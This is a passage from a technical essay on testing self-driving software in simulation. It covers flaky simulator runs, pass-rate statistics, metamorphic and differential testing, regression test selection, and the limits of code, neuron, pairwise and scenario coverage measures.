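The simulator also has to produce what the car's cameras would see. Many newer simulators reconstruct streets and vehicles from recorded drives. If a recording shows a parked car only from behind, the simulator may draw its front badly when the tested car approaches from the other side.

In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such errors change the outcome. They reconstructed nine scenes from Waymo's public driving data and removed every moving road user except one vehicle. That vehicle cut in front of the tested car, approached from the opposite direction or stood still facing it. Running two versions of each behaviour in every scene gave 54 runs of 16 seconds. A planner that works from camera images drove the tested car, following each plan for half a second before receiving new images.

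The researchers ran the tests with two versions of the other vehicle, one made with Street Gaussians, an existing reconstruction method, and the other with their own method, which generates a complete vehicle from a single recorded image. The planner and the other vehicle's movements were the same in both sets of runs.

| Version of the other vehicle | Runs without a collision | Average shortest predicted time to collision |
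|---|---|---|
| Street Gaussians | 12 of 54 | 0.80 s |
| RECAST | 34 of 54 | 2.15 s |

Changing how the simulator drew one vehicle changed at least 22 verdicts. The RECAST vehicles looked more like real ones on standard image measures, which suggests that many of the extra collisions seen with the older version were false alarms. But Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the encounters with real cars, so the 20 remaining collisions could be due to the planner or to errors in the new images.

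### Different verdicts on identical runs

Even a realistic simulator may give different results when a team runs the same test twice. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measures how common flaky tests are in two widely used simulators, CARLA and BeamNG.

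They scored each run with numbers such as the shortest distance to another vehicle, and compared each number with a threshold to decide whether the run passed. If *n* runs of one test produce the scores *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the test's soft flakiness is

SF = max(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ) − min(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ)

A test is hard flaky if its verdict changes between runs because some scores fall on one side of the threshold and some on the other. The team generated 1,000 random tests for each of four combinations of simulator and driving system, and 100 for a fifth, Transfuser, which was slow to run. They ran every test ten times. The table shows the share of tests that were hard flaky on each requirement.

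| Simulator and driving system | Staying in lane | Distance from other vehicles | Distance from fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular, with neural networks) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end network) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
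| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty single-lane road | 0.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The tests in the last two rows used the same simulator and driver, but small differences were far less able to grow on the empty road. The other rows are harder to compare because both the driving system and the simulator could contribute to the variation.

Discarding flaky tests would remove situations that the software only just handles, which are some of the most useful in the suite. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), which presents the test-selection tool SDC-Scissor, reports that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests were flaky and excludes them from its data. But when Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests in the CARLA simulator, only one showed something physically impossible, a road that disappeared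 from under the car. The others showed unstable control or small differences in otherwise normal driving, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and narrowly missed it in others.

Running each test only once misses many failures. In 1,000 random tests of Pylot, running each test once found 19 violations of the distance to other vehicles, while running each ten times and taking the worst result found 66. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests were flaky, so that a team could save time by repeating only those.

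A newer study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, found even more flakiness in CARLA. When they ran 220 standard scenarios ten times each with a more recent version of Transfuser, the results varied in 96 of them (43.6%). In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, they tested a different driving system, and the results varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table because they counted any change in the number of violations, such as one collision in one run and two in the next, even if the car failed both times.

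Most of this variation may be avoidable. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs already differed within the first three sets of sensor data, probably because of how the simulator set up the scene. The variation mainly affected collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly for the traffic, while stop sign violations did not vary. Osikowicz and colleagues note that the version of CARLA they used has a known problem in its collision detection, which may explain part of the result.

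The load on the computer can affect how much results vary between runs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that variation in the CARLA simulator stayed within acceptable limits only if the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less and each run ended at the first collision. The driving software can also cause variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift-control system whose simulator was fully repeatable, but whose results varied because the control software used a randomised search to assign lifts.

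### Turning a verdict into a rate

Suppose a test passes 90% of the time with both the old and the new release. If the team runs it once with each, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the old release passes and the new one fails. A suite of 100 such tests would show, on average, nine false regressions and nine false repairs.

The team can get a more reliable verdict by comparing the pass rates of two releases, but this takes many runs. Ten passes in a row are weak evidence that a release passes the test reliably, because a release that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten times in a row in about one of every 20 attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 60 runs of each release. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that its CARLA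 scenarios took about 13 minutes on average. At that speed, the 120 runs needed for a single stored test would take about 26 hours on one machine.

Another option is to run each test in two simulators and trust the verdict more when they agree, an approach that *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) develops. The paper cites earlier work in which two simulators together predicted the failures of a more faithful model better than either did alone. But agreement doesn't rule out errors that both simulators share, such as traffic that always gives way.

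### When the simulator is itself learned

A learned world model is a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. Developers can use one as a simulator by giving it the recent past and the car's next action, from which it generates the traffic or camera images that follow. Such a simulator can reproduce behaviour that nobody has written rules for, but it has the problems of other learned components. For example, retraining it to draw cyclists better may change how simulated lorries merge.

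The test harness is another source of change. Huo and colleagues, whose faulty averaging code appeared in the first section, kept the weights of the video model V-JEPA 2 fixed and changed only the harness. Each of their 506 tests pairs a physically possible video with an impossible one, which might show a solid object passing through a barrier. The model should predict the possible video more accurately. The researchers ran each test with four lengths of preceding video and counted the correct verdicts, treating a two–two split as inconclusive.

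| Harness | Conclusive tests | Majority correct | Accuracy on conclusive tests | Tests whose result category differs from the official harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the averaging fault | 470 | 227 | 48.3% | 11 |
| Official version | 470 | 228 | 48.5% | – |
| Different use of preceding video | 442 | 226 | 51.1% | 214 |

In the last row, the model got two fewer tests right, but accuracy rose by 2.6 points because 28 fewer tests were conclusive. 114 tests passed under fewer of the four settings than with the official version, and 100 passed under more. Checking only whether the majority verdict had changed would have missed 43 of the 114 regressions. Huo and colleagues conclude that teams should treat the harness as part of the system under test and give every version its own identifier.

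The experiment used short synthetic videos and no driving software. V-JEPA 2 also scored about as well as random guessing, so a more capable model might be less affected by such changes. Still, anyone building a learned driving simulator must make similar choices about how much of the past to give the model and how to process its output. Changing one of these choices could alter the simulated traffic and therefore the verdict, even if the driving software stays the same.

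A team that updates its simulator and its driving software together therefore can't tell which update changed a verdict. It can learn more by running both software releases in both simulator versions. The numbers here, for 200 runs of one merging scenario, are invented.

| | Old simulator | New simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 190 passes | 160 passes |
| New release | 188 passes | 158 passes |

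Nearly all of the drop from the stored result (190) to the latest one (158) came from the simulator, as the other two results show. Comparing the stored and latest results alone would suggest that the new release is much worse.

The comparison doesn't always give such a clear answer. Suppose the old release passed 190 runs in both simulators, while the new release passed 160 in the old simulator and 190 in the new one. The new release might have a fault that doesn't show up in the new simulator. Or it might drive into situations that the old simulator predicted badly and the old release never reached. The team can't tell which explanation is right by running more simulations. It would have to compare both simulators with real traffic in the same situations, from recordings or on a test track.

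### Comparing results without knowing the right answer

Even with a reliable simulation, a team still has to judge whether the car drove correctly. If it has no oracle for a manoeuvre, meaning no way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect, the team can use comparisons as a partial substitute.

One method relies on metamorphic relations, which are known links between the outputs for two related inputs. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, explain it with a program *f* that should compute the sine of a number. A tester who doesn't know the sine of *x* can still check that *f*(*x*) equals *f*(*x* + 2π). In general, a relation has the form

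if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are related in a given way, then *f*(*x*₁) and *f*(*x*₂) must be too

For a car, the relation might be that rain must not make it drive faster, or that it must respond to a stopped school bus the same way in the dark as in daylight. A program can pass such a test and still give wrong outputs, just as a program that always returns zero satisfies the sine relation.

Differential testing runs two versions on the same inputs and flags every difference in their outputs. It needs no rules about driving, but it doesn't distinguish improvements from regressions, and it misses any mistake both versions make. The toy network from the earlier sections shows these limits when the old version is the network before any repair and the new version is the network after one training step on the bus in daylight.

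| Scene | Right action | Old version | New version | Differential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus in daylight | stop | drives on | stops | flags a difference |
| School bus in the dark | stop | drives on | drives on | flags nothing |
| Parked yellow lorry | drive around | drives around | stops | flags a difference |

The differential test flags one repair and one regression but doesn't show which is which, and it misses the failure to stop for the bus in the dark. The relation between daylight and darkness catches that failure in the new version, which stops only for the bus in daylight. But the old version satisfies the relation because it wrongly drives past both buses.

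Yousefizadeh and colleagues combine differential and metamorphic testing in a system called CoCoMagic, which looks for scenarios where the old and new versions violate a metamorphic relation to very different degrees. In CARLA tests of Interfuser, an end-to-end driving system, it found more distinct severe differences than simpler search methods. The relations help testers judge whether a difference matters for safety, which differential testing alone can't do. In the toy example, this combination would usefully draw attention to the bus in the dark. But it would also make the update look like a step backwards in the two bus scenes, although the new version handles one of them correctly and the old version handled neither, so someone still has to look at what the car did.

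Both methods are less reliable when simulation results vary from run to run. If two runs of the same release can differ by half a metre in their distance to a cyclist, a difference of that size between releases may come from the simulation rather than the software. Comparing repeated runs of the old release shows how much variation to expect. A tolerance wide enough to allow for that variation will also hide small real changes.

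### Choosing which tests to rerun

Simulated tests are slow and may need many repetitions, so a team wants to skip any that an update can't affect. Rothermel and Harrold's rule skips tests that never reach changed code. After retraining, it can't skip any test that uses the network, because every such test uses the new weights.

Jiang and colleagues describe two ways to select tests without tracing code. One is to choose inputs on which the model is uncertain, and the other is to look for patterns in past results. SDC-Scissor, for example, uses features such as the shape of the road to predict which simulated tests are likely to expose a failure. Both methods can save time, but neither guarantees that the skipped tests still pass. Uncertainty only partly predicted the negative flips in Yan and colleagues' experiments, and the failures of earlier releases may poorly predict those of a retrained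 one.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, studied whether testing a replaced module alone can predict how the replacement affects the whole system. They used simulated robot arms that complete a task in four phases (reach, grasp, lift and place), with a separately trained network for each. After replacing one network, a team can test it alone or rerun the whole sequence, which takes more work.

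On a task in which two robot arms fit a peg into a hole, one candidate network succeeded in 88% of its own tests, while the others reached 32% at most. Including the strong network changed the success rate of the whole task by up to 52 percentage points. Measures of how differently the candidates behaved on existing data did not identify the strong network. In differential testing, the size of a change in behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on performance.

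Qin and colleagues then compared selection methods on 48 updates.

| Method | Decisions that matched the reference | Cost relative to rerunning everything |
|---|---|---|
| Test the new module alone | 36 of 48 (75%) | none per decision |
| Rerun the whole task every time | 36 of 48 (75%) | 100% |
| Test the module, and rerun the whole task in close cases | 39 of 48 (81.25%) | 50% |

Full retesting sometimes disagreed with the reference, partly because the reference counted an update as a regression unless it improved the success rate, while full retesting and the other methods accepted a drop of up to five points. The combined method agreed with the reference on only three more decisions than full retesting did, so the evidence better supports the claim that it halved the testing effort without doing worse.

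Testing one module alone may not transfer from the robot to driving. The robot's networks take turns, and each starts from the position where the previous one left the arms. In a car, perception and planning run at the same time and may exchange learned representations. Testing the new perception model alone would have missed the problem in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the old driving policy couldn't use its output.

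A driving team could first replay recorded data through the retrained component, which takes little compute, and send the scenarios whose outputs changed to closed-loop simulation. It should also simulate a random sample of the scenarios it would otherwise skip. Suppose it would skip 9,000 stored scenarios, runs 300 of them chosen at random and finds no regressions. If single runs give dependable verdicts, the rule of three puts the share of regressions among the 9,000 below about 1% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 90 regressions. At 13 minutes per scenario, the sample takes 65 hours on one machine, compared with 1,950 hours for all 9,000.

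## What coverage can mean when the inputs have no limit

Rerunning all 9,000 stored scenarios would tell a team whether a new release still handles them, but not how much of driving they represent. Testers usually express this as coverage. A coverage criterion is a rule that names a set of items, such as lines of code or kinds of traffic situation, and gives the share of them that a group of tests has exercised:

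coverage = (items that at least one test exercised) / (all items in the set)

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a coverage figure must have three properties to be useful. Adding a test must never lower it, test order must not affect it, and it must have a known maximum so that a team can tell when to stop. These properties don't determine what to count. Researchers have proposed counting parts of the software or kinds of input, but a test suite can reach 100% on either count while the car still fails.

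### Lines of code

The most familiar criterion is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that ran during testing. In the Zune's date loop, a single test on 1 January 2009 runs every statement, and it passes because the faulty loop handles that date correctly. Branch coverage is stricter and requires every check to come out both true and false. The loop's inner check, whether the day count exceeds 366, comes out false only on 31 December of a leap year, so a tester has to run a date that freezes the player to complete branch coverage.

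Branch coverage exposes the Zune bug because the program has a separate branch for the date that goes wrong. A neural network has no separate lines of code for the inputs it gets wrong. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input ran 100% of the code for most of the networks they tested. One of those networks, based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design for steering from camera images, correctly output a left turn for one image but a right turn, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version. A test on the first image would have reached full code coverage and missed the failure on the second.

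Stricter code coverage criteria don't solve the problem. One such criterion, MC/DC, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) argue that full MC/DC coverage of a network is trivial if its units apply a smooth function, because those units contain no conditions to test. They argue that it is intractable for a large network whose units switch between zero and a positive output, because there are too many conditions to cover.

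### Neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons, the units that make up a network, instead of lines. Let *N* be the set of neurons, *T* the set of test inputs and out(*n*, *x*) the output of neuron *n* on input *x*. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold *t*, and neuron coverage is

NC(*T*) = (number of neurons with out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*) / |*N*|

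The paper's formula has "for all *x*", but the description and the algorithm show that a neuron needs to exceed the threshold on only one input to count as covered. At 100% coverage, every neuron has done so at least once. The idea is that neurons detect different features, so tests that leave many neurons inactive also leave much of what the network learned untested.

The toy network from the earlier sections can reach 100% neuron coverage and still make mistakes. We can treat its two features, "red lights flashing" and "large yellow body", as neurons that output 1 or 0, and its final score as a third neuron. After training on the daylight clip, one image of a school bus in daylight activates all three, and the car correctly stops. Neuron coverage is then 100%, but the car still drives past the bus in the dark and stops behind the parked yellow lorry.

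DeepXplore, the program that Pei and colleagues built around this measure, starts from an image on which several similar networks agree. It calculates how changing each pixel would affect one network's disagreement with the others and the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. It then changes the image in small steps to increase both. Constraints keep the image plausible, for example by allowing only its brightness to change. If the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the image. Across 15 networks, including three for steering, the program found on average one image per second that caused a disagreement, running on a laptop.

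These results established that the program finds mistakes, but not that neuron coverage helps it find them, because the program also searches directly for disagreement. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to structural coverage criteria in general. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples, inputs altered to cause a mistake, throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural examples were very sparse. They concluded that the faults found in high-coverage testing were more likely due to the search for adversarial examples than to the coverage.

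*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the connection on eight networks, including two DAVE-2-type steering networks. The study first measured neuron coverage on sets of 100 ordinary images, after scaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1.

| Network | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
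|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 (photographs) | 96.5% | 12.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| ResNet56 (photographs) | 95.1% | 26.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| DAVE2 (steering) | 78.1% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 0.7% |

The same images can thus yield almost complete coverage or almost none, depending on a threshold that testers have no obvious way to choose.

The researchers then added a term to two standard methods of making adversarial images. The term rewards more even activation within a layer, which tends to raise neuron coverage. They varied the strength of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites. For each combination of network, method and threshold, they calculated the correlation between a suite's neuron coverage and the share of its images that caused a mistake. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only 2 were strongly positive (at least 0.7), both for a network that classifies handwritten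 digits. For the steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

The negative correlations may partly reflect the experiment's design. The added term and the attack compete for the same small changes to an image, and the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% with the term at its strongest. Coverage reached in another way might do less harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn specifically against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, but they don't call it useless.

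### Finer counts and whole layers

One response was to replace the single threshold with finer divisions. As *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes it, *k*-multisection coverage takes the range of each neuron's output on the training data, cuts it into *k* sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

KMNC(*T*) = (sections reached by at least one test) / (*k* × |*N*|)

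A related criterion, boundary coverage, counts outputs outside the range seen in training. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) justifies targeting unusual activity on the grounds that states ordinary inputs rarely produce are more likely to accompany mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

Both criteria still measure each neuron separately. With *k* = 2, the toy network has six sections, one high and one low for each neuron. The school bus in daylight reaches the three high sections, and a grey car with neither feature reaches the three low ones. The network handles both scenes correctly, so two passing tests give 100% coverage. They miss the two failures because each occurs when one feature is present and the other is absent.

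Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted much of this criticism. They pointed out that neurons in a layer work together and that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the result. Their alternative, NLC, measures how widely the outputs of a layer vary and how strongly they vary together. For a layer with *m* neurons,

NLC (layer) = (1/*m*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*i*, *j*)|

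where cov(*i*, *j*) is the covariance of neurons *i* and *j* over the tests, and the total is the sum over all layers. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC tracked the diversity of test suites for images and text, and that using it to guide test generation exposed more varied errors.

Kim and colleagues object that NLC lacks the properties a coverage measure needs. Suppose two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in one neuron. The variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though no test was removed. Yuan and colleagues had proposed updating the value only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The value rises from 25 to 62.5 if the tests with 5 and −5 come first, but stays at 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no upper limit, so no value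 corresponds to 100% coverage.

Kim and colleagues also question how researchers evaluate coverage measures. A suite made up only of edge cases may find many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour, so a weak link between a coverage measure and fault detection doesn't prove that the measure fails to capture breadth. This is a fair reply to Harel-Canada and colleagues, but it means a driving team can't use the measure to support the claim it would most like to make, that higher neuron coverage means fewer undiscovered faults.

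The most recent evidence comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which applied older and newer coverage criteria to language models. Coverage reflected the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with added noise, which suggests that the criteria responded mainly to novelty. Using neuron coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples (the paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56% as the increase). It is unknown whether driving networks behave the same way, but nothing in these results suggests that a high score on any criterion can replace testing particular situations.

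Neuron coverage is also hard to use in regression testing, because retraining can change what the neuron at a given position does. When Li, Xiao and colleagues retrained a perception model from new random weights, it held much the same information in a different arrangement. The same tests can therefore produce different neuron coverage in two releases. To compare a test suite's coverage between releases, a team needs to count items that don't change when the weights do.

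### From a sentence to a concrete scenario

Kinds of traffic situation are one such set of items. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is written in words, a logical scenario uses parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario fixes a value for each parameter.

| Level | Example |
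|---|---|
| Functional | The car approaches a school bus, which stops and puts out its stop arm |
| Logical | Speed of the car 20 to 60 km/h; distance to the bus when the arm comes out 10 to 90 m |
| Concrete | Speed of the car 42 km/h; distance to the bus 35 m |

The scenario classes in the earlier sections can be functional, meaning defined in words, or logical, meaning defined by ranges. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) turns a concrete scenario into a test case by adding criteria for passing and failing. The word "concrete" causes some confusion, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates scenarios that fix whole trajectories from those that fix only a list of attributes. Tests in closed-loop simulation do not fix the tested car's path in advance.

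The simplest measure of scenario coverage is the share of functional scenarios in a catalogue that have at least one test. Even 100% coverage can miss failures. A car that stops for the bus at 42 km/h and 35 m may fail to stop at 55 km/h on a wet road, and the catalogue would count both cases under one entry. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that a single logical scenario can produce infinitely many concrete ones, depending on how finely its parameters are divided.

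### Counting combinations of parameters

Suppose the logical scenario for the school bus has 20 parameters, including speed, distance, light and rain, and the team chooses five values for each. Full parameter coverage is

coverage = (different combinations tested) / 5²⁰

The denominator is about 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations, which would take about 3 million years to run at one second per test. Even then, 100% coverage would include only the five chosen values of each parameter, so a car that passed at 40 and 50 km/h could still fail at 45 km/h.

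Pairwise testing reduces the work by requiring only that every pair of values from two different parameters appear together in at least one test. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs of parameters, each with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so

pairwise coverage = (pairs of values tested) / 4,750

A test contains only one of the 25 value pairs for any two parameters, so the suite needs at least 25 tests. With 20 parameters, 25 tests aren't enough. Each pair would have to occur exactly once, so each of a test's 20 values would appear in four other tests, and no other test could share more than one of those values. That would require 80 other tests, but there are only 24.

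Fifty tests are enough, however. The construction starts with a table of 25 rows and six columns, in which each parameter's five possible values are numbered 0 to 4. The first two columns, *a* and *b*, run through all 25 pairs, and the other four are the remainders of *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b* after division by 5. Any two of the six columns contain all 25 pairs. Each of the 20 parameters then gets a different label (*i*, *j*), with *i* and *j* between 1 and 6. The parameter takes its values from column *i* in the first 25 tests and from column *j* in the next 25. The labels of any two parameters differ in at least one part, so in at least one half of the suite the two parameters follow different columns and go through every pair.

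Pairwise testing reduces 3 million years to 50 seconds, but it is certain to expose a failure only if one or two of the chosen values are enough to cause it, whatever the other parameters are. That assumption is often plausible for hand-written code, where a check may involve only one or two variables, but less so for a network, which adds up the effects of many features.

Suppose a network gives a stopped school bus a score of 1.0 in good conditions, and low sun, rain and a partly hidden bus each lower it by 0.2. The car stops if the score exceeds 0.5. Four tests cover every combination of any two of these conditions being present or absent.

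| Low sun | Rain | Bus partly hidden | Score | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1.0 | stops |
| no | yes | yes | 0.6 | stops |
| yes | no | yes | 0.6 | stops |
| yes | yes | no | 0.6 | stops |

The suite has 100% pairwise coverage and every test passes, but when all three conditions occur together, the score is 0.4 and the car drives on. A team could also require every triple, but the number of tests grows quickly. In the 20-parameter example, any three parameters have 125 combinations of values. The 50 tests leave out at least 60% of them, and covering all triples takes at least 125 tests. Even that larger suite could still miss a failure that needs four conditions.

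### Projection coverage

Cheng and colleagues generalise this idea and add weights, so that important combinations can require more than one test. Experts choose *n* criteria, such as weather or road type, and divide each into classes. A projection keeps *k* of the criteria and ignores the rest. For each combination of classes in each projection, let *c* be the number of tests that fall into it and *w* the number required. Then

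*k*-projection coverage = Σ min(*c*, *w*) / Σ *w*

where both sums run over all possible combinations in all projections. Extra tests beyond the required number don't count. With *k* = 2 and every *w* equal to 1, this is pairwise coverage.

One of their examples has six data points and three criteria with three classes each. Three of the points fall into the combination (2, 0, 2), two into (1, 1, 1) and one into (0, 2, 0). If every combination requires one point, the result depends heavily on *k*.

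| Criteria considered together | Combinations filled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Two | 9 of 27 | 33% |
| Three | 3 of 27 | 11% |

With *k* = 1, the figure gives no hint that the data contain only three kinds of scene.

For 20 criteria with three classes each, full coverage requires about 3.5 billion combinations, while 2-projection coverage requires only 1,710. 3-projection coverage requires 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 (the paper gives 10,260, apparently a slip). One test covers many of these combinations at once, but Cheng and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient suite for triples is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their prototype instead adds scenarios one at a time, choosing each to raise coverage as much as possible, and generates images from them to test a detector for cars ahead.

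The method also lets experts exclude combinations that can't occur, such as snow on the road inside a long tunnel. This keeps impossible combinations out of the denominator, but a rule that wrongly excludes a rare combination also removes it from the list of gaps, so nobody will test it.

### Where to draw the cells

Speed, distance and light vary continuously, so a team has to divide each range into cells before it can count how many its tests cover. Menzel and colleagues mention an approach by Schuldt that combines equivalence classes, their boundary values and combinatorial methods. They note that it generates tests systematically but lacks a way to determine meaningful coverage.

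Suppose the distance to the bus when the arm comes out ranges from 10 to 90 m, and the software fails only between 41 and 43 m. A team with four 20-metre cells might test the midpoints, 20, 40, 60 and 80 m. All four tests pass and coverage is 100%. Tests no more than 2 m apart would be certain to find the failure, but the team would need about 40 values for distance alone. A full grid for a failure this narrow in ten parameters would need about 40¹⁰, or 10¹⁶, tests. The team also doesn't know in advance how narrow the failure is.

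The coverage figure also depends on how the parameters are divided into cells. If a suite has exactly one test in each cell, halving the cell width along every parameter lowers coverage from 100% to 25% with two parameters, and to about 0.0001% with 20, even though the tests and the software haven't changed. A coverage figure for continuous parameters therefore means little without the list of cells.

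Testers of hand-written code can take the boundaries between cells from the thresholds in the source. A network has no written thresholds, so testers usually base the cells on human categories like "dusk" or "light rain".

### The operational design domain

A team that wants a single figure for the whole system can apply the same counting to the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is approved to operate:

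ODD coverage = (cells of the ODD with at least one test) / (all cells of the ODD)

At 100% coverage, the team has tested at least one situation in every cell. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes a functional operational design domain (ODD), stated in words, from a logical ODD, stated as parameters. The functional ODD covers more situations, and the paper calls the mismatch between the two a major source of gaps in specifications.

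The incident on a San Francisco freeway in November 2026 shows how such a gap can arise. The verbal description "freeways in the Bay Area" includes a freeway on which highway patrol vehicles are deliberately holding up traffic. A logical ODD with road type, speed, weather, light and traffic density would put that scene in the same cell as an ordinary slowdown. A test in ordinary slow traffic would then count as covering the cell, but the car could still try to pass the patrol vehicles. It is not public whether Waymo's own description had this gap.

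### Why full coverage can't rule out failures

Each criterion misses some failures for the same reason. A coverage percentage is the share of listed items that the tests cover, and somebody has to choose the items, whether they are lines, neurons, pairs of values or cells. Coverage is therefore always relative to a description of the software or its inputs. NLC doesn't use a list, so no NLC score counts as 100%.

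The description is also finite, while traffic situations vary continuously, so at least one item must stand for an unlimited number of situations. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but for a one-megapixel camera with 256 levels for each of three colours, that number has more than seven million digits. No suite could test every image, so testers have to group images, and any grouping ignores some differences between them.

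The last step, that a failure may depend on one of those differences, is an empirical claim, and it isn't true of every program. The aircraft network that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired receives only five numbers, so a description with those five parameters omits nothing that could affect its output, though their ranges must still be divided finely enough. A camera network receives far more information than any list of parameters contains. The DAVE-2 network steered differently because of a slight darkening that a category such as "daylight" would not capture.

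These steps show that a release can have 100% coverage and still fail within the covered items. They don't show whether such failures exist or how common they are. A release with full coverage of a crude description could still be excellent, but showing that requires other evidence, such as the failure rate in a random sample of real encounters.

The omitted factor can be outside the car. In the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, the Waymo car drove past the school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. A test suite whose coverage was measured by road layout, light, weather and the position of the bus could have reached full coverage of that scene even if the remote agents in its tests always answered correctly.

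Engineers can add the missing factor once they know about it. Suppose they add "remote agent's answer" as a 21st parameter with five possible values, and every old test used the same one. The old suite, which had 100% pairwise coverage, would now cover 4,850 of 5,250 pairs, or 92%, although it has never tested a wrong answer. It had the same gap before the parameter was added. Coverage of full combinations would drop by more, since a suite that had covered all of them would now cover only 20%.

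A description can also come from data instead of experts. Kim and colleagues mention input domain coverage, a method that trains a network to summarise each input as a short list of features and then counts combinations of those features. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection and might include differences that experts would overlook. But the summary is still finite, and a network trained without examples of a police traffic break is unlikely to have learned a feature for one.

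### Known gaps and where to spend effort

Supporters of coverage can accept all of this and reply that they never took 100% coverage as proof of safety. They think coverage is useful because the items that are still empty show a team where to test next.

In scenario coverage, an empty cell for "stopped school bus, dark, rain" is reliable evidence that the suite contains no such test, and an engineer knows exactly what to build. A filled cell is much weaker evidence that the software handles those situations. If the software fails in 2% of the situations in a cell, one random test has a 2% chance of finding the problem, and the team needs 35 tests for an even chance. Full coverage with one test per cell can therefore miss most failures this rare, even when the scenario description includes everything that matters. With the weights in projection coverage, a team can require 35 tests in a cell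 where a failure could injure a child and one in a cell where it would only delay a passenger.

The reply is less convincing for neurons, because an inactive neuron doesn't correspond to a scene that anybody knows how to build. Cheng and colleagues point out that engineers can't enforce the meaning of an individual neuron and can only try to infer it afterwards. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool whose reports help developers inspect a model's internals during testing, which may help them understand the network. But neuron coverage did little to guide the search for errors in the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, and the results of Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that using it as a guide can do harm.

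Even a good list of scenarios becomes less useful when a team's goal is to raise the percentage covered. The quickest way to fill a cell is with its easiest example, such as an unobstructed bus for "school bus in the rain". The team can limit this by drawing tests at random within each cell, or by choosing difficult parameters before it runs the software.

Recorded drives can be used to check whether the list of scenario types is complete. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes identifying concrete scenarios in recordings and assigning each to an existing logical scenario or to a new one. Each new logical scenario is a gap that the coverage figure didn't reflect, because the missing type wasn't in the denominator. The list is incomplete if the fleet keeps finding new types, but if it stops finding them, the list may be nearly complete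 or the remaining types may be too rare to have appeared yet.

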